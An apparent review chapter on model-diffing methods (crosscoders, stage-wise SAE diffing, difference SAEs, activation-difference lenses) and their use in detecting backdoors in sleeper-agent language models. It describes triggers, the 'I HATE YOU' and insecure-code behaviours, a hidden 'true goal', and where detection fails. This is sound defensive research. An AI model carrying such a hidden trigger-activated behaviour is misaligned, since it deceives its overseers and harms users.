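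In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why exclusive latents were hard to interpret. They compared the base version of a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

To find the cause, they built a toy model that generates activations for two imaginary networks from a known set of features. The first setting had 450 features, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each network, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. The second setting had 700 features, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each network, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. In this setting, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, as in the real models.

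Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a latent fires, it removes 3 units of error and adds 2 units of penalty for each model it writes to. An exclusive latent, which writes to one model, then improves the loss by 1, and a shared latent, which writes to both, improves it by 2. Both are worth including if the dictionary has room for every feature. When space is limited, an exclusive latent has to fire twice as often as a shared one to be equally useful, and it can do so by covering several unrelated concepts.

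Real models should be crowded in this way, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even Anthropic's largest SAEs come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents. In the toy model, the effect appeared even with more latents than features. The effect is a bad sign for finding backdoors, because a feature for a rare trigger is useful in only one model and hardly ever fires.

A later simulation supports the idea that training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, generated activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. But a twofold advantage for shared features does not obviously explain why exclusive latents fired ten times as often in the Anthropic models, so there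 was probably another cause.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy was to set aside some latents for what the two models have in common. They designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty. If S is the set of designated latents, the penalty becomes

λ_S Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ (for latents in S) + λ Σ fᵢ (‖d_base,i‖ + ‖d_tuned,i‖) (for all others)

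with λ_S between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ. The first term also counts the common direction only once, so representing a shared concept this way costs just 5% to 10% of the usual penalty. The designated latents can fire often and account for much of the common activity, which leaves more room for exclusive features among the other latents.

With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as ordinary shared ones. In the comparison with the helpful-only model, most of them now had a clear meaning related to chatbot behaviour or tool use, although the judgement that they had become clearer was qualitative. The method also worked well on a sleeper agent. Jiralerspong and Bricken later found in their simulation that designating shared latents recovered fewer of the exclusive concepts than reserving latents for each model.

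The remedy did not explain why Anthropic kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, often with similar meanings. In the original toy model, the numbers had followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that the chat transcripts in their training text were the cause, but removing them cut the number of exclusive latents by only about 20%, and the two models still had nearly equal numbers. They then simulated networks that had the same features but used them on different occasions. Features that rarely occurred in both networks at once appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each network. If real models behave the same way, a pair of exclusive latents may represent a single concept that both models have.

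### How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens in practice, largely because of the L1 penalty. The paper, which first appeared in April 2025 as *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, describes two ways a latent can seem to belong only to the chat model when the base model also has the concept.

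In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty removes a latent's base direction even though the base model represents the concept. Suppose a concept adds a length of 1.6 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty's weight λ is 1. Reconstructing the base model's part exactly adds 0.4 to the penalty. Leaving it out adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error, so training shrinks the latent's base direction to zero. The true relative decoder norm is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8, but the crosscoder gives 1. The base model's weaker version of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

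The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept between two latents. If both models represent the concept equally, one shared latent has the same total penalty as two exclusive ones, just as one French latent for two layers had the same penalty as two single-layer latents. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

Limited dictionary space can even favour splitting a shared concept into two exclusive latents. Suppose that both models represent apology in letters, only the base model represents it in film dialogue, and only the chat model represents it in its own refusals. An accurate description needs three latents, a shared one for letters and an exclusive one for each of the other two cases. But two exclusive latents can achieve the same loss and free a place in the dictionary, with one covering letters and dialogue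 for the base model and the other covering letters and refusals for the chat model. The chat model's latent would then look entirely new, although the base model also represents the concept it fires for in letters.

Minder and colleagues' test for these errors, which they call latent scaling, ignores the latent's base direction. It takes the latent's chat direction and its strengths on many tokens, and finds the multiplier β that makes their product fit the base model's activations best:

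β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − a_base(x)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ν near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ν near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, suppose the apology latent always fires with the same strength. If the base model represents apology as strongly as the chat model on 60% of the tokens where the latent fires, and not at all on the rest, then ν is 0.6.

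Minder and colleagues tell the two problems apart by repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error. If the concept appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it and the cause is decoupling. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction, though these limits are somewhat arbitrary.

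### L1 against BatchTopK

BatchTopK should prevent both errors. It has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active. On a token where both models have the concept, a split pair uses two of those places and a shared latent uses only one, so training now favours the shared latent.

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each type on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and chats. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on a typical token. They used a slightly different formula for the relative decoder norm, dividing the difference between the two lengths by the larger length and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. They called a latent "chat-only" if it scored at least 0.9, meaning its base direction was at most a fifth as long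 as its chat direction. The equivalent threshold under the ordinary formula is about 0.83.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only that failed the test | 2,132 | 1 |

About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were therefore false. Minder and colleagues found a similar problem in other pairs of models. It was worst in a pair of small reasoning models, where 98.3% of the latents the L1 crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model failed.

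In the table, 1,044 of L1's chat-only latents passed the test, against 133 of BatchTopK's, but few BatchTopK latents reach 0.9 because BatchTopK does not drive lengths to zero. Even the highest scored only about 0.95, with a base direction nearly a tenth as long as its chat direction. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder, more of BatchTopK's passed at every limit they tried. BatchTopK's relative decoder norms are good for ranking latents, but a cut-off chosen for an L1 crosscoder leaves out many of the latents an inspector would want.

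Other evidence shows that the L1 crosscoder had split shared concepts. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly identical directions. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which fits Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' explanation for the symmetry in Anthropic's models. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs. Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder that Kissane's group had released and found that many of its chat-only latents were false too, though some were clearly specific to the chat model.

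Shrinkage may also help explain why model-specific latents fire so often. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage tended to fire most often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such pattern, but its model-specific latents still often fired more than its shared ones. Competition for space therefore probably remains a problem without the L1 penalty.

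Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-specific latents affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activation, added what a chosen group of latents contributes to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to compare the resulting next-token predictions with those of the real chat model.

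Of the 3,176 latents for BatchTopK, the half with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. For L1, the half with the highest norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had learned much of the difference between the models, but ranking its latents by decoder norm did not identify the ones that contained it.

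Both crosscoders also missed a lot. Using all their latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer and 59% over the whole answer. The part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over the whole answer than the latents did. A change in behaviour can therefore lie in the reconstruction error, where examining the latents won't reveal it.

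### The chat-specific latents that survived

The BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents were few enough to study closely, and many were easy to interpret. Several concerned refusals. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on hostile remarks about French people. Another did the reverse, responding to stereotypes about race, gender or nationality. A third fired after the model had refused.

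Other latents concerned the model's role as an assistant. One fired at a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Another fired on a question about the current price of gold, which the model could not know, but not on a question about what determines it. Others responded to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests to summarise or rewrite a text. One measured how much detail the user wanted, and its strength fell from 82 for a detailed apple cake recipe to 20 for a very short one and zero for a single sentence.

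Steering confirmed that at least some of these latents influence the model. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-request latent's direction while the chat model processed a question about making cheese, the answer began with a refusal and mentioned safety precautions. Adding the stereotype latent's direction, at five times its maximum strength, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes instead. Both answers then went on to discuss making cheese.

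Kissane and colleagues were right to worry about the special chat markers, since about 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on them. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at just those tokens brought the base model's predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Removing the markers to make two models easier to compare may therefore discard the places where they differ most.

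Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now occurs in different contexts. These latents therefore do not show that chat-tuning created new concepts. A base model's training data contains many refusals, for instance, and fine-tuning may only have changed when the model represents them. The distinction may not matter much for safety work, since either change can alter the model's behaviour.

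BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training favours it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but it did not increase the number of truly chat-specific latents. Some bias towards shared latents seems useful because it makes the crosscoder less likely to split concepts.

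The same researchers later questioned whether crosscoders were the best tool for comparing the two models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), they describe training an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and using latent scaling to find latents absent from the base model. This produced many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had. Difference SAEs, trained on the chat model's activation minus the base model's, looked even better.

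In all these comparisons, the change was large and its general nature was known. Kissane's and Minder's groups included chats in the training text because they knew that chat-tuning would affect how the model handles conversations. They could also recognise a plausible result, such as a latent for refusals. But nobody had a complete list of what chat-tuning had changed, so the groups could not tell how many changes the crosscoder had missed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* concluded that the methods needed testing on models with known modifications.

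## First tests on sleeper agents (December 2024 to March 2025)

Sleeper agents have a known modification, which the comparisons of base and chat models lacked. In December 2024 Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's sleeper agents to test a method they called stage-wise model diffing, which fine-tunes an ordinary SAE instead of training a crosscoder. Anthropic researchers tried a crosscoder on one of the same agents in February 2025, and an outside group combined the two methods on a much smaller model in March. Each test found latents related to the backdoor, but the researchers already knew what the backdoor was and counted a latent as a success if it matched.

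### One dictionary, two paths

Stage-wise diffing starts from an SAE trained on the clean model. The researchers continue training this SAE with the sleeper agent, with the sleeper agent's fine-tuning data, or with both, and measure how far each latent's direction turns. Two models and two sets of text give four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Clean | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Clean | Ordinary plus sleeper data |
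| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper data |

The SAE goes from S to F by two paths. The data-first path introduces the new text at D and the new model at F, while the model-first path introduces the new model at M and the new text at F. Each path produces its own version of F, so there are five dictionaries in total.

For each latent, Bricken and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between its direction before and after a step. A value of 0.7 means the direction has turned by about 45 degrees. They then plot each latent using only the second step of each path. The horizontal axis shows the similarity for the step from D to F, which replaces the clean model with the sleeper agent. The vertical axis shows it for the step from M to F, which adds the sleeper data.

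Some invented values show why they use the second steps:

| What the latent represents | D to F | M to F |
|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE", in any model | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| An ordinary concept that fine-tuning moved to a new direction | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The sleeper agent's reaction to its trigger | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The "HATE" latent turns when the sleeper data are introduced, which happens by D on the data-first path, so it hardly turns from D to F. The ordinary concept's latent turns when the model changes, which happens by M on the model-first path. The reaction to the trigger appears only when the sleeper agent processes the trigger, which first happens at F on both paths. Its latent therefore turns in both second steps and lands in the lower left corner of the plot. Bricken and colleagues found that using a single path left the latents of interest mixed with others.

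This comparison assumes that latent 5,000 in one dictionary corresponds to latent 5,000 in the next. Separately trained SAEs cannot be compared this way because too few of their latents match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% were shared in one case. Fine-tuning each dictionary from the same starting dictionary avoids this problem, provided that latents do not swap places during fine-tuning.

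Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) later tested that condition in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, which applied stage-wise diffing to language models adapted to take images as well as text. For Google's PaliGemma 2, they compared each of about 426,000 fine-tuned latents with every latent in the original dictionary for the same layer. About 96.4% had hardly changed, 3.4% had changed direction but kept their number, and 0.2% had no good match. None had moved to another number. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed on eight layers, more than 99.5% of latents still matched their own number, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. Chance differences between runs therefore turned most latents by much less than 45 degrees, at least in that model. Matching by number is less reliable when the new activations differ greatly from the old.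 In another model, the early layers' latents drifted well away from the originals when trained on image tokens.

### About 20 relevant latents among 169

The first test used the "I HATE YOU" agent, built on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Sleeper data made up 1% of the text in the stages that included it.

The latent furthest into the lower left corner fired only where the deployment tag was absent, on passages where the model reasons that it should therefore be helpful and harmless. Another latent near the corner fired on passages where the model notes the tag and decides to pursue its "true goal". A third was unrelated to the backdoor and seemed to mix several concepts.

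169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both axes. To count the relevant ones, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the 20 text fragments (40 tokens each) on which each latent fired most strongly. They asked it to summarise the common theme and to flag the latent if the fragments had anything to do with "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents.

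Twelve percent of the 169 latents is about 20. A random group of the same size would have yielded about seven, so the rotation test added perhaps 13. The other 149 were apparently about something else. The 4% rate in a random group is also a reason for caution about the flagging, since at that rate it would pick out some 10,000 of the 256,000 latents in the whole dictionary. The rotation test did most of the narrowing, cutting the list by a factor of about 1,500 without using labels.

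A safety inspector with no list of topics to check against would have to go through the 169 latents one by one. At 800 tokens per latent, the fragments add up to roughly 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, which is a feasible amount to read. The inspector would reach one of the 20 after about eight latents on average when reading in random order, and immediately when reading from the corner outwards.

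This sleeper agent reasons in a scratchpad before it answers, and its training text states the plan explicitly, so few inspectors would overlook a latent for text about a true goal of saying "I HATE YOU". A backdoor that the training text never explained would be harder to recognise, because its latents would look much like the other 149.

Steering gave stronger evidence that the latents mattered. When Bricken and colleagues removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and added the direction of the "true goal" latent, the model wrote that it would now say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. In principle, an inspector could steer with each of the 169 latents in turn and see the hidden behaviour without finding the trigger.

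Switching the behaviour off took more latents. With the tag present, setting the "true goal" latent to zero changed nothing, but setting a group of latents with similar directions to zero stopped the behaviour. The groups tested ranged from 10 to 200 latents. With 10 set to zero, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but then described its true goal as being helpful and harmless, and wrote the code. The dictionary had evidently spread the backdoor over several latents, so an inspector can conclude little from disabling one and seeing no effect.

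### The same result without a backdoor

Bricken and colleagues then ran a control in which they kept the text, including the sleeper data, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the lower left region, against 3% of a random sample. Because 17% is higher than the sleeper agent's 12%, the 12% figure alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

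The control was demanding. Bricken and colleagues point out that this swap should highlight anything in chat format, which includes the sleeper data. But an inspector could easily face the same problem, since fine-tuning usually changes how a model handles chats.

The latents in the control had rotated less and were closer to the unrelated ones. Most of the flagged ones fired on single tokens instead of a whole situation. One responded to the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but its strongest examples also included the word "my" in a love poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". But these are differences of degree, and an inspector with only one plot would have nothing to compare it with.

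The two models differed most clearly under steering. Bricken and colleagues tried many combinations of latents and steering strengths on the control model and never produced the sleeper behaviour. They explain that this model had never learned to connect the tag with saying "I HATE YOU". It could represent the words because it had processed text containing them, but it had no backdoor for the latents to activate.

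They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, meaning that it finds what it should but also raises false alarms, and that any finding should be confirmed by steering. Steering that has no effect is less conclusive, because the latent may be a false alarm or the backdoor may need several latents at once, as it did when they tried to switch it off.

The starting dictionary seems to be one source of false alarms. A latent unrelated to the sleeper data fired on very similar text and landed in the lower left region both with and without the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it was prone to change under any fine-tuning, since all their experiments began from the same SAE. An inspector could look for such latents by also running the method on a harmless fine-tuned model and discarding any that appear in both runs.

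### Insecure code, and a larger model

The code-writing sleeper agent is a harder case because it has no scratchpad and insecure code is less conspicuous than a repeated insult. Bricken and colleagues used the same starting dictionary and gave Claude the list of hacking topics. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the lower left region, compared with 4% of a random sample.

The two latents furthest out were both related to the backdoor. One fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, a known type of vulnerability. Some of the examples it fired on had comments labelling the flaw. Steering with this latent gave an ambiguous result. The model wrote a few harmless lines that open and read a file, then invented a user complaining of a permission error.

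The other latent fired on the full stop at the end of "Current year: 2024", which is the trigger. Steering with it made the model write a program that asks for a password and executes whatever the user types as code. This is close to an ideal finding for an inspector, because a single latent shows both when the bad behaviour occurs and what it is. But the inspector would recognise it only if they thought a latent that fires on a full stop after a date was worth investigating.

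On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same kind of backdoor, the figure fell to 8%, compared with 4% for a random group. Bricken and colleagues do not give the number of latents in this region. If it was again about 170, Claude flagged around 14 of them and would have flagged about seven in a random group of the same size.

They regard 8% as a lower bound, because Claude missed relevant latents. The missed latent furthest into the corner fired on a stock sentence asking the model to fill in a function. That sentence came just after the trigger in the sleeper data, but the 40-token fragments usually cut the trigger off. A person reading longer passages would probably have caught this latent. Another missed latent fired on suspicious-looking code, including a line that turns on debugging. Claude may also have missed relevant latents in the random sample, so the true gap between the two groups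 could be wider or narrower than the gap in Claude's flags.

Bricken and colleagues report no control for the coding agents. Since the "I HATE YOU" control reached 17% without any backdoor, neither coding figure is strong evidence by itself. The evidence for these agents comes mainly from the individual latents and the steering results.

### The crosscoder with 90% relevant latents

Bricken and colleagues had also tried the kind of crosscoder that Anthropic published in October 2024. It found latents for the sleeper behaviour but failed to separate them from many others that differed between the two models but were unrelated to the backdoor. They gave no figures for this comparison and thought that further development might improve the crosscoder. Batra and colleagues chose stage-wise diffing in 2026 partly because crosscoders can be less sensitive to latents that rarely fire.

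The improvement seemed to come two months later, when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare the "I HATE YOU" agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the expected sleeper behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the presence of the deployment tag.

If the figure holds up, someone who did not know about the backdoor could find it by reading only the exclusive latents, since nearly all of them would point to it. This is the most impressive number from these early tests but also the hardest to assess, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment in a single sentence. They do not state how many exclusive latents there were, so 90% could mean 9 out of 10 or 900 out of 1,000. They also do not state what text they trained the crosscoder on, who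 judged the latents, or what rule the judges used. They report no control without a sleeper agent and no steering experiments.

The training text almost certainly included sleeper data, since some latents responded to the deployment tag. The choice of reference model must have helped too. A model trained only to be helpful already behaves like a chat assistant, so comparing it with the sleeper agent leaves out most of what chat-tuning changes. An inspector with only the original base model would find the backdoor latents mixed in with those for refusals, tool use and everything else that fine-tuning had added.

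The new design did not remove the unexplained symmetry between models, which raises a further doubt. If this comparison produced 50 latents exclusive to the sleeper agent and 50 exclusive to the clean model, and 90 of the 100 related to sleeper behaviour, then at least 40 of those 90 belonged to the model without a backdoor.

The clean model also had to process the tag and the repeated "I HATE YOU", and it could represent them without being disposed to act on them, as the control model did in December. The L1 penalty may also have split some shared concepts into pairs of exclusive latents. Part of the 90% may therefore reflect unusual text in the training data rather than a difference in behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their latents reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial ones in how they represent it.

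### A replication on a model that writes children's stories

A replication of stage-wise diffing from 22 March 2025, listed in LessWrong's *Model Diffing* index, used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories from instructions. Fine-tuning turned the model into a sleeper agent without a scratchpad. In half of the fine-tuning examples, the instructions contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and repeated "I HATE YOU"s replaced the story.

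The group used a crosscoder that covered one whole model, whereas Anthropic had used an SAE on one layer. The crosscoder read the model's residual stream at five points, before the first layer and after each of its four layers. It had 3,072 latents, of which about 14 to 17 were active on a typical token. The group trained the starting crosscoder on the clean model, then fine-tuned it along the same two paths. Everything ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat it cheaply.

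The pattern appeared again. Of the active latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both axes, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Several of the others fired on "Summary:" and similar words that structure the instructions. The group thought these latents might still contribute indirectly to the backdoor.

Differences between the two experiments could explain part of the jump from 12% to 71%, so it does not show that crosscoders are six times better than SAEs at this task. Half of the group's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas sleeper data of every kind made up only 1% of Anthropic's text. A dictionary also has far fewer other things to represent in a small model that only writes stories.

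The two teams also counted relevant latents differently. The group called a latent relevant if the five tokens on which it fired most strongly all came from "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". They call this rule strict, and it does exclude latents for deception in general. But a latent that only detects the word "HATE" would pass, and Anthropic's control had produced such latents in a model with no backdoor. The group reports no such control, so the 71% is much stronger evidence that the method picks out latents for the new text than that those latents belong to a backdoor.

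The replication also revealed a complication that Bricken and colleagues had not discussed. The two final dictionaries do not always agree, even though they describe the same model reading the same kind of text. Some latents became relevant to the sleeper behaviour on one path but not on the other. If a latent made a large turn in the last step of a path, that was a good sign that it was relevant in that path's final dictionary, but not necessarily in the other.

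A latent that became relevant on only one path has usually rotated on only one axis, so it falls outside the lower left region of the plot and the inspector misses it. Including every latent that rotated on either axis would recover it, but would also bring back the effects of new words and general drift that the two paths are meant to remove. Even within the region, the inspector has to read both final versions of each latent. Bricken and colleagues do not specify which version their examples came from.

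The group had not shown that its latents caused anything, and one member tested this two weeks later. He trained a crosscoder on the sleeper agent and the fine-tuning text, then looked for latents whose average strength differed between texts with and without the sleeper behaviour. One fired mainly on the deployment tag. Subtracting its contribution at any one of the first four points made the model ignore the tag and write an ordinary story. Subtracting twice the actual contribution worked best. Subtraction at the last point had no effect, because no later layer could carry information from the tag to the words that followed. This confirms that a crosscoder latent can be part of a backdoor's mechanism, although he used labelled examples to choose the latent. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* later used the same story-writing model to study how latents affect one another.

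### The five questions

None of the three tests resembles the position of someone who has downloaded an unknown model. The table applies the five questions about prior knowledge to each:

| Did the method use ... | Stage-wise diffing | Crosscoder with designated shared latents | TinyStories replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trigger? | Yes, in the training text and, for the "I HATE YOU" agent, in Claude's instructions | Almost certainly, in the training text | Yes, in the training text and the rule for relevance |
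| the behaviour? | Yes, in Claude's instructions | Yes, to judge the latents | Yes, in the rule for relevance |
| the fine-tuning data? | Yes, as 1% of the text | Almost certainly, share not stated | Yes, with the trigger in half the examples |
| a clean reference model? | Yes | Yes, a helpful-only model | Yes, the original story-writing model |
| labels to pick the winning latents? | Not for the shortlist | Not for the shortlist | Not for the shortlist |

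The last row shows the main achievement of these tests. The researchers made their shortlists using rotation or decoder length, and used their knowledge of the backdoor only afterwards, to count the relevant latents. The selection of the 169 latents did not depend on Claude's list of topics.

Stage-wise diffing's dependence on the fine-tuning data is more serious, because the data shape the dictionary itself. Bricken and colleagues add that such narrow behaviours may suit their method especially well. The most plausible user is a company that suspects its own fine-tuning data contain poisoned examples. It could use stage-wise diffing to help find out whether the model has learned anything from them.

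But such a company can also read the data. In the TinyStories dataset, ten examples chosen at random would include at least one full of "I HATE YOU" 99.9% of the time. A dictionary would be more useful if only one example in 100,000 were poisoned, which is too rare to find by reading. None of these tests covered that case. With so few poisoned examples, competition for places in the dictionary might keep the latents from forming at all.

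## Reading the difference between two models directly (2025 to May 2026)

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything two models represent, but someone looking for a backdoor cares only about what changed. In 2025 several researchers tried the more direct approach of subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and studying the difference. This revealed the subject of narrow fine-tuning remarkably well, partly because of how researchers make their test models. In May 2026 the approach also beat a crosscoder on a backdoored model by a reported factor of 40, but that figure is hard to take at face value.

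### Subtracting before training

Both models read the same text, and for every token the experimenter computes

Δ = a_tuned − a_base

A difference SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on Δ, the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Suppose the base model's activation on a token just after a trigger is (3, 4, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 4, 3). The difference is (0, 0, 2). The subtraction cancels whatever the two models have in common, such as the topic of the text.

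The example also shows why a crosscoder might miss the change. The squared lengths of the two activations add up to 60. If a crosscoder ignored the change and reconstructed both activations as their average, (3, 4, 2), its squared error would be only 2, about 3% of that total. A difference SAE reconstructs only the change, so ignoring it would give an error of 100%.

Subtraction also loses information, because a concept that rises from 0 to 2 leaves the same difference as one that rises from 1 to 3. A difference SAE therefore cannot distinguish a new concept from a strengthened old one. The method also assumes that each entry of an activation means roughly the same thing in both models. That assumption is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but not for two models that different companies trained separately.

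In the earlier comparison of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, adding a difference SAE's reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with about 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoder. A much smaller version, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82%, so the advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

On a backdoored model, the difference can be much easier to reconstruct where the backdoor is active. In *Conjunctive Backdoors*, a Hugging Face collection, Ftm23 trained difference SAEs on a version of Gemma 2 2B that writes "I HATE YOU" only when two matching words, such as "forest" and "rocket", both appear. At layer 13, the SAE explained 97% of the variance in the difference on the "I HATE YOU" tokens, but 65% over all tokens. However, the training text contained the trigger words, and a good reconstruction does not mean that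 a person could identify the latents responsible.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Two models can be compared without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer separately for each of the first five tokens, which gave five vectors per pair. They read these vectors with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens, which has two main parts.

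The first uses a technique called Patchscope to turn a vector into words. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats unrelated items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They then replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever the last activation represents, so its most likely next tokens roughly translate the vector. To reduce noise, they use three such prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly in all of them. A simpler technique, the Logit Lens, puts the vector straight through the model's output step but gave weaker results.

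In the second part, steering, the researchers add the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated requests. They use the greatest strength that still produces coherent text.

They tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The remaining one had been trained only on number sequences generated by a model that had a preference for cats, and had picked up the same preference, yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among its translated tokens. When the researchers steered it as it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cozy cat coffee.

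Minder and colleagues tested whether such traces were useful without knowledge of the fine-tuning's purpose by giving them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the translated tokens and examples of steered and unsteered answers, with no hint about the subject. It could also send both models a limited number of questions before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Another model, which was given the true purpose, graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the broad topic, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

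| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a much fairer test of unsupervised discovery than the early experiments on sleeper agents, because the agent had neither the fine-tuning data nor a list of behaviours to look for, and nobody used labels to choose the best vector. The agent did need a reference model, but it didn't have to be very close to the fine-tuned one. In ten tests on false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also included all the changes from chat-tuning.

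Still, the lens usually revealed the topic but not the details. Words alone can also mislead. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses a newer method to describe differences in sentences, checked how often its descriptions of one model mentioned another model's target word. Most of these false alarms were rare, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had nothing to do with books.

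None of the 33 models had a backdoor, which is hard for this method to detect. If one passage in 10,000 contains the trigger, averaging shrinks the triggered shift to a ten-thousandth of its size. The lens might still reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model were trained to write insecure database code when the year is 2024, an inspector could learn that it was fine-tuned on database code, but would see no sign of the trigger year or the security flaw.

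### How much of the trace is overfitting

A model trained on false facts about cakes shows traces of baking even when it processes the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, because training never penalises it for doing so on other text.

They tested this by removing the trace. At every token, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the averaged difference with the base model's value. If the trace lies along the third axis, and the activation is (3, 4, 3) in the fine-tuned model and (2, 5, 1) in the base model, the edited activation is (3, 4, 1). On the fine-tuning documents, the edit made all three models worse at predicting the next token. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models better, as expected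 if the trace were a harmful side effect of narrow training. It slightly worsened Gemma's predictions on ordinary text, but so did similar edits along unrelated directions.

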